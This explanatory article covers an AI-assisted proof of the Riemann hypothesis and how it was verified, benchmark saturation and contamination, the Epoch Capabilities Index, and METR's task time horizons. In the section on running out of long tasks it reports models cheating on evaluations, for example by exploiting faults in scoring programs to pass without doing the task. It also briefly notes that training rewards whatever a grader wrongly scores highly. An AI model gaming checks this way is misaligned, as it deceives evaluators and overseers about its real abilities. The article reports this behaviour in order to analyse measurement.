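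Alpöge's note, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a joint effort. He wanted to adapt Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, but that proof uses a calculus technique with no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge chose the approach and a substitute for the technique, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he also admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

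### What the checks of the Riemann proof established

A successful Lean check shows that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the famous problem. Members of the Lean community have long warned that a faulty claim may rest on an altered theorem or an added assumption. The day after the release, the two organizations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, endorsed a statement certifying that the theorem and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describe the checks.

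| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The theorem is not the real Riemann hypothesis | Two comparison tools matched it to Mathlib's existing definition |
| The proof contains a hidden assumption | The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checking program has a bug | Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness |
| Malicious code in the files deceives the checker | The checkers read an inert export instead of the original files |

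Mathlib's definition also predates the proof. It appears in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have shaped it to suit Claude's argument. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed. The checks cover the generalized hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not broader versions of the hypothesis.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day. By then Alpöge had apologized for joking that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, a claim newspapers had repeated as fact.

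An error in the logic is now very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided how its rules apply to a proof found with AI.

Mathematicians are far from understanding the proof. No mathematician had read the short version through when it appeared, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Rubinstein's 265-page account, written with help from three companies' AI systems, still has gaps. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, says mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

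This gap matters for the argument from games. Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof seemed to require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing types. If Claude built a new theory, it did something sceptics had little reason to expect from practice on checkable problems. The proof looks more like a very deep search if Claude instead combined known tools on an enormous scale. At first glance, Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, which relied on many familiar ideas. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell.

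The length of the original proof shows little, because by ITHome's account only 6.6% of it was the final argument. The rest built the tools, many of which were established theories missing from Lean's library. Humans may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the same day, after almost twelve years of work without AI. His former adviser Brian Conrad calls it credible and sees no major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

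### When more work becomes checkable

Formal mathematics, like chess and Go, has fixed rules, a clear goal and results that are easy to check, so the proofs are consistent with the premises of the sceptical argument. But they refute a stronger claim that people often attach to the argument, that methods built on these features would work only on toy problems. The argument still applies to old game programs such as AlphaZero, whose strength at chess never made it useful for anything else. It applies less well to Claude, a general model that also writes software and answers ordinary questions.

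The argument's relevance to the future depends on its claim that most human work lacks a clear goal and an easy way to practice. The share of work that lacks them can change. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, notes that DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project is cataloguing open problems in a form a computer can check. Programmers can write tests, and engineers can build simulators. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI.

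The accuracy of the check matters as much as having one. If the system that is right in 1% of attempts has a checker that accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about half the accepted answers are correct. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 9%. Developers can train one model to grade another's essays or business plans, but training then rewards whatever the grader wrongly scores highly. KataGo's network had also learned to evaluate positions, and its attackers won by finding ones it evaluated incorrectly.

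Even within mathematics, only some of the work can be checked automatically. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it explains anything, and the AI systems that do well at proofs are much weaker at explanation. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz described OpenAI's October write-ups as not especially readable. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further and says that such a proof isn't mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her objection doesn't count against the systems' ability to prove theorems, but it shows that a checker can miss the part of a job that its practitioners value most.

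Prose is another example. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Mowshowitz, still found it very hard in late 2026 to get good detective fiction from the best models, although other users praised the writing of Google's Gemini Neon, and no automatic check can settle that disagreement. In other jobs the answer is clear but arrives late. A company may wait years to learn whether its strategy worked, and it can't replay the decision a million times. A manager or negotiator deals with people who change their behaviour in response. It is also hard to check whether a problem is worth the effort, a judgement that Alpöge made for the Riemann proof. Much of AI research mixes this kind of judgement with experiments a computer can score.

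AI may be able to do work that cannot be readily checked, because language models also learn from what people have written about it. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematical results alone cannot rule that out, so forecasts about work that is hard to check must be based on tests of that work.

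## Benchmark scores and combined capability indexes

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they mainly cover the kind of work on which AI has advanced fastest. Each one also measures a limited range of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty separates models well near that level but poorly above or below it. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier.

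### How quickly AI has exhausted hard tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Some recent tests have lasted about a year or less.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, written to resemble research. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

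ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In August 2025 GPT-5 solved 9.9% of it and Grok 4 about 16%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Six months later Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a simple game with no instructions, where it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve essentially all the games. ARC Prize found that the best model at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the standard conditions.

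| Test | Earlier best score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 16% (August 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

Researchers keep finding tasks that the newest models do badly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a complex board game in which models struggled to learn from their earlier attempts. Developers also cite tests of professional work, which still have room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which covers scientific work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a nine-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which puts its score at about 74%.

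### Why a rising score can mislead

A model may have seen the test during training. Suppose it can solve 40% of a set of problems, but its training data included the answers to a fifth of them. It would get that fifth right, plus 40% of the rest, and score 52%. If the next model saw twice as many answers, its score would rise to 64% with no gain in ability.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had this fault and another. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the checks for at least 82 of them (59.4%) rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved all 500 problems but had those 82 solutions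 rejected would score only 84%, so a score near 100% might be a sign of memorization. In September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Correcting a test can also make its earlier and later scores less comparable. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50 at launch. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from different sets of problems, but this cannot explain much of the rise. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 42 of 43 problems, and it would still have scored 84% if the set had included seven more problems and it had failed them all.

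Two models' scores may also cover different tasks. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives 59.3% for the earlier Astra. If that figure uses the same scoring, the new Astra got about 64.5% and Fable 59%. Astra would still lead by about 2.5 points if Fable had got full marks on the nine missing tasks, and by about 10 if it had got zeros.

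The software around a model can affect its score more than any of this. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which discards a model's reasoning after every move so that all companies' models face the same conditions. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

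Astra's lower score is the fair comparison with Claude Opus 5's 30% in July. The higher score better reflects what Astra can do with its memory intact, but part of its lead over other models' standard scores comes from the adapter software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers could not use that adapter, so we don't know how much similar help would have improved their models' scores. ARC Prize also cautioned that neither score proves AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

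Developers choose which results to announce. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that we should read their launch documents as advertising to customers and investors. The numbers may still be accurate, but this is a reason to want independent tests. Epoch AI runs many tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. Its *FAQ* says this reduces cherry-picking but does not stop developers from optimizing their models for particular benchmarks.

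### How the ECI combines many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model has an ability C, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to find the values that best reproduce the whole table of results.

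Suppose three models took some of three tests:

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Test Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | – |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 12% |
| New | – | 73% | 88% |

The formula makes α(C − D) the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 for a score of 50%, and about 1 for 73%, 2 for 88%, −1 for 27% and −2 for 12%. It rises by 2 on test Y and by 4 on test Z between Middle and New, so Z has twice the slope of Y.

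The data don't determine the size of a point, so Epoch AI chooses it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If we give Middle and New those scores, Y has a slope of 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, Z has a slope of 0.2, and both have a difficulty of 140. If X has the same slope as Y, Old is 20 points below Middle, at 110. Old and New are therefore 40 points apart, although they never took the same test. With real data, estimating X's slope would require another model's result on X.

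Actual scores never fit this neatly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. A single number hides such differences. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of benchmarks that every model still fails. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives each benchmark its own level of noise and each model a range of plausible abilities. New results can shift the scores of old models.

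Slopes help explain why some tests saturate so fast. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and the programming test WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 15 points a year, they cross that range in under eleven months on ARC-AGI and in more than two years on WeirdML. Scores on a steep test can therefore rise quickly while overall progress stays steady.

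That does not seem to fully explain the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. With a slope of 0.21, rising from 0.5% to 62.7% would take 28 ECI points, or almost two years at 15 points a year. Models made that gain in under six months. Either scores on the new test rise far more steeply with ECI, or models improved at this kind of task much faster than they improved overall. Scores near zero are also a poor guide to how far a model is from success.

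### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI looks for a change of pace by testing whether the scores of models that set a new record on release fit one straight line or two. Its first analysis covered 17 such models, from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend, and 8 April 2024 left the smallest errors. Scores rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although the fitted slopes give 85%.

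Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more adjustable values. Epoch AI therefore used measures of fit that penalize the extra values. Two lines still scored better, with odds of about six to one on the stricter measure. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines scored better 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the measure. The speed-up had a 90% range of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and it could have begun anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

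*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar bend in April 2024, when progress sped up 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold it had set for detecting an acceleration. In tests on simulated data, its detector usually caught a real doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If acceleration and steady growth were equally likely beforehand, and the detector never missed an acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of acceleration from 50% to only 72%.

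In September 2026 Epoch AI separated the records of reasoning models from those of non-reasoning models. Reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and non-reasoning models had gained 6 between March 2023 and February 2025. The drop from 15 in the earlier analysis to 14 does not indicate a slowdown, because the earlier analysis gave a range of 13 to 18 and used a different set of records.

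OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after every date in Epoch AI's range for the bend. The method may explain part of this gap, because it forces the two lines to meet and so cannot show a sudden jump. In December 2024 the full version of o1 scored 7.5 points more than the best non-reasoning model of that month, and the lines can only reach such a score if the bend comes earlier.

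The growth rate since then hardly depends on those early models. Refitting Epoch AI's published scores gives 13.9 points a year without o1-mini, and 14.6 without either o1-mini or o1.

The slow period before the bend is much less certain, because it depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it led the index for about a year, more than three times as long as any later model, according to Epoch AI. Without GPT-4, the records of non-reasoning models rise by about 11 points a year instead of 6. In the longer series, the best score also rose quickly up to GPT-4's release, from about 109 in December 2021 to 126, or 13 points a year. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but the pattern looks as much like a pause between two fast periods as a slow period followed by a fast one. Progress has clearly sped up compared with 2023, but the evidence that it is now faster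 than in any earlier period is weaker.

What the index measures is also open to question. The essay *General capability* points out that researchers write tests to suit current systems and developers then train for those tests, so the benchmarks depend partly on the models. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

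### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend in 2026

AI progress in 2026 may have continued at the pace set in 2024, made a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, or entered a new, faster trend.

Todd set out the case for acceleration that spring. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and two months later it announced Mythos, which had dramatic hacking abilities. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos was about six months' worth of progress in two months. Todd guesses that this version includes more long programming tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming skill matters more for AI that helps build better AI.

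He considered two causes that could make the faster pace last. Models might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would help with tasks of any length, or they might already be making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. But he thought it more plausible that the cause was a fluke, catching up with rivals or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. He concluded that it was too early to tell.

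Gary Marcus was more dismissive. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he accepted that Mythos was much better at programming but pointed to a graph by Naam in which it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He attributed much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models, such as tools that run and verify code, and expected these gains to be largest in programming and mathematics. He also compared people who extend the curves indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college.

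The numbers support Marcus on the trend. Outsiders converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161 for Mythos, and Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line gives 159.5 for that date, with a 90% range of about 157 to 164. The converted score and Anthropic's chart both come from the same Anthropic data, so the score is not independent evidence against the chart.

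Estimates of Mythos's gain differ mainly in which earlier model they start from. Mythos scored six points higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had scored 155. That is about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But Mythos moved the frontier by only 2.4 points, or about two months of progress, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 158.6 in March.

Marcus's point about tools is relevant to whether larger models alone can keep producing gains and to which kinds of work will improve. It doesn't show that the gains are unreal, since a customer who needs working code benefits whether the improvement came from the model or from the software that checks its output.

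Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. A line fitted only to the reasoning models' record scores up to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. The table compares the line's predictions with later scores, including the 167 that Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date (2026) | Predicted ECI | Actual ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.8 | About 161 (converted) | +2.2 |
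| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 161.7 | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.1 | 162.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 164.3 | 167 | +2.7 |

All four models beat the prediction, but by less than the uncertainty in a typical score, about three points either way. If the pace had doubled in April, GPT-6 Astra should have scored about 170. A one-time gain of about two points that spring, or roughly two months of progress, fits the results well. A speed-up of about 50% from April also fits well and would have put Astra at 167, but it would not explain why GPT-5.5 Pro was already ahead of the prediction that month.

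The ECI is therefore evidence against a dramatic acceleration across the whole field by September, but it cannot be used to distinguish a small jump from a moderate speed-up. It also might not show an acceleration limited to long programming tasks, the kind Todd cares about most. Later models will provide a stronger test, because the gap between a faster trend and the old one would grow every month. Epoch AI's trend predicts a score of about 168 for a model released in mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. A score above 174 would exceed the 90% range.

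## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in a unit that anyone can understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task, whereas a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR's chart of time horizons is probably the best-known evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially, and it suggests that the growth sped up around 2024.

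### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. From January 2026 until an update that November, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact, and a longer one might be training a classifier. A program scored every result.

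METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to finish the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two, four and eight hours average to four hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

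METR then gives the model tools for writing and running code and has it attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The constant b sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer, and a is larger for more capable models, which shifts the whole curve up. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the odds are even, so log₂ t equals a/b. At the 80% time horizon, the odds are four to one.

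Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the best fit has a = 4.16 and b = 0.693, so that each doubling of task length halves the odds:

| Human time | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

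METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Small tasks also don't add up to a longer one, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is still a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

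| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
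| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged test that METR (2026) released in January. The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the estimate for an early version of Mythos comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder.

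The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR fitted lines to its old set of 170 tasks and to the new set of 228:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both long-run lines.

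On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter when the trend is fitted from a later start date. We would expect this if progress had sped up, and Epoch AI's comparison of different curves also favoured acceleration. But a later start date leaves fewer AI models to fit the trend to. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and no range for the doubling time since 2024.

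Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, although most of the models were the same. Estimates fell at the start of the trend and rose at the end. On the new set, the estimate fell by 35% for GPT-4 and by 57% for a later version of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. If the penalty is too strong, the curve is too flat. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which probably explains why the strongest models' horizons had been too high. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Metavert reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5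 hours to about 12.

The correction affects the doubling time much less than the start date does. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the final horizon by 20% removes 0.3 of a doubling, which lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. After METR updated its chart in November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

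### Running out of long tasks

METR can only measure a model well if the test includes tasks the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The interval for the length of tasks it can complete runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress if that length doubles every four months. METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy", Lee reports. The ranking of models is more certain than such intervals suggest, because the intervals mostly reflect how the results might change with a different set of tasks, and every model takes the same ones.

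Adding more long tasks narrows the uncertainty. In January METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Only five of all 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

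METR also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend line, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that does the same. Once the best models passed 16 hours, the trend line on the older tasks could no longer show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

Cheating makes the upper end even harder to measure. For example, a model might find a fault in the scoring program and pass without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such cases, and human reviewers check the results. In METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

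How we count cheating can change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding four times without cheating, failing three times and succeeding three times by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if we count the cheating as failure, 57% if we leave those attempts out, and 70% if we count them as successes. On a curve with the same slope as in the earlier example, the corresponding 50% horizons are 11, 21 and 37 hours. The real estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed even more, ranging from slightly below the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to almost seven 40-hour weeks.

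In November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, which added much longer tasks. The Information reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The new test can measure longer tasks than the old one could, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates. Errors in these estimates are hard to find because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive.

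### Does a 50% success rate mean much?

Someone who checks every result can gain a lot from a system that succeeds half the time, by keeping only the good work. A company that sends the output straight to customers can't do this. According to an objection published in Marcus's newsletter, unsupervised commercial use needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

On the invented curve above, the model with a 64-minute horizon at a 50% success rate has a horizon of 3.4 minutes at 95% and only 39 seconds at 99%. METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the point at which models become useful by a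 fixed amount of time. In the example, the 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings behind the 50% one, or about 26 months at four months per doubling.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can often do some of them reliably and consistently fails at others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A user who learns which tasks a model can do may therefore succeed much more than half the time, but retrying the others will rarely help.

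### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. When Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks for messiness, none of the models they tested reached a 30% success rate on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

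METR accepts much of this. It says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. But it defends the trend by pointing to other areas. Across nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, it found growth close to the original seven-month doubling.

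However, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, which puts them three to four years behind at seven months per doubling. Witkin's 30% figure describes the models of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do, but his objection to reading the horizon as a measure of general work is sound. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

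In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover two kinds of task and come from one organization, but they support the view that progress on checkable work doesn't fully carry over to work that needs judgment.

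On some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the correlation was low for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

This affects how suddenly AI might take over a type of work. On the invented curve, a model's chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 6% to 94% over eight doublings, which take less than three years at four months each. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls this pattern a rapid surge and questions whether it holds more widely. If success depends only weakly on task length, the curve is flatter and the same improvement takes more doublings. AI would then get gradually better at many tasks at once.

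### How long is a human hour?

METR times skilled people who are new to the material, like a freelancer on the first day of a project. An employee who already knows the code would be faster. METR says its figures therefore probably overestimate how long an expert needs. Naam mentions an estimate that the difference could be as much as tenfold, in which case a task that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week might take an insider half a day.

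A tenfold error at every length would lower all the horizons by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But familiarity may speed up long projects more than short ones. In that case, measuring against insiders would make the recent gains look smaller and the trend slower.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not stand for equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty did rise roughly that way over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

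METR's chart still seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The fast trend since 2024 therefore seems to reflect growing ability, even though the best models crossed the flat region in that period. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may rise at a different rate for longer tasks, so a doubling from one week to two might not mean the same as a doubling from one hour to two.

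### Was the speed-up a one-time gain?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that the faster trend comes from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning (RL). As Ord also argued, expanding RL added little to total training compute only while RL was a small share of it. The post's best guess was that time horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027.

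Even a temporary speed-up would leave a permanent gain. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years produces about 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old pace. Models would then have horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, putting them two years ahead of it. According to the post, the speed-up happened without faster growth in compute costs, so capability may depend less on total compute than people had thought.

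*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some support to the RL explanation. The study tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about once a year since 2019. The much faster growth on METR's tasks may therefore depend on long reasoning and tool use, which developers train with RL. However, the two studies used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

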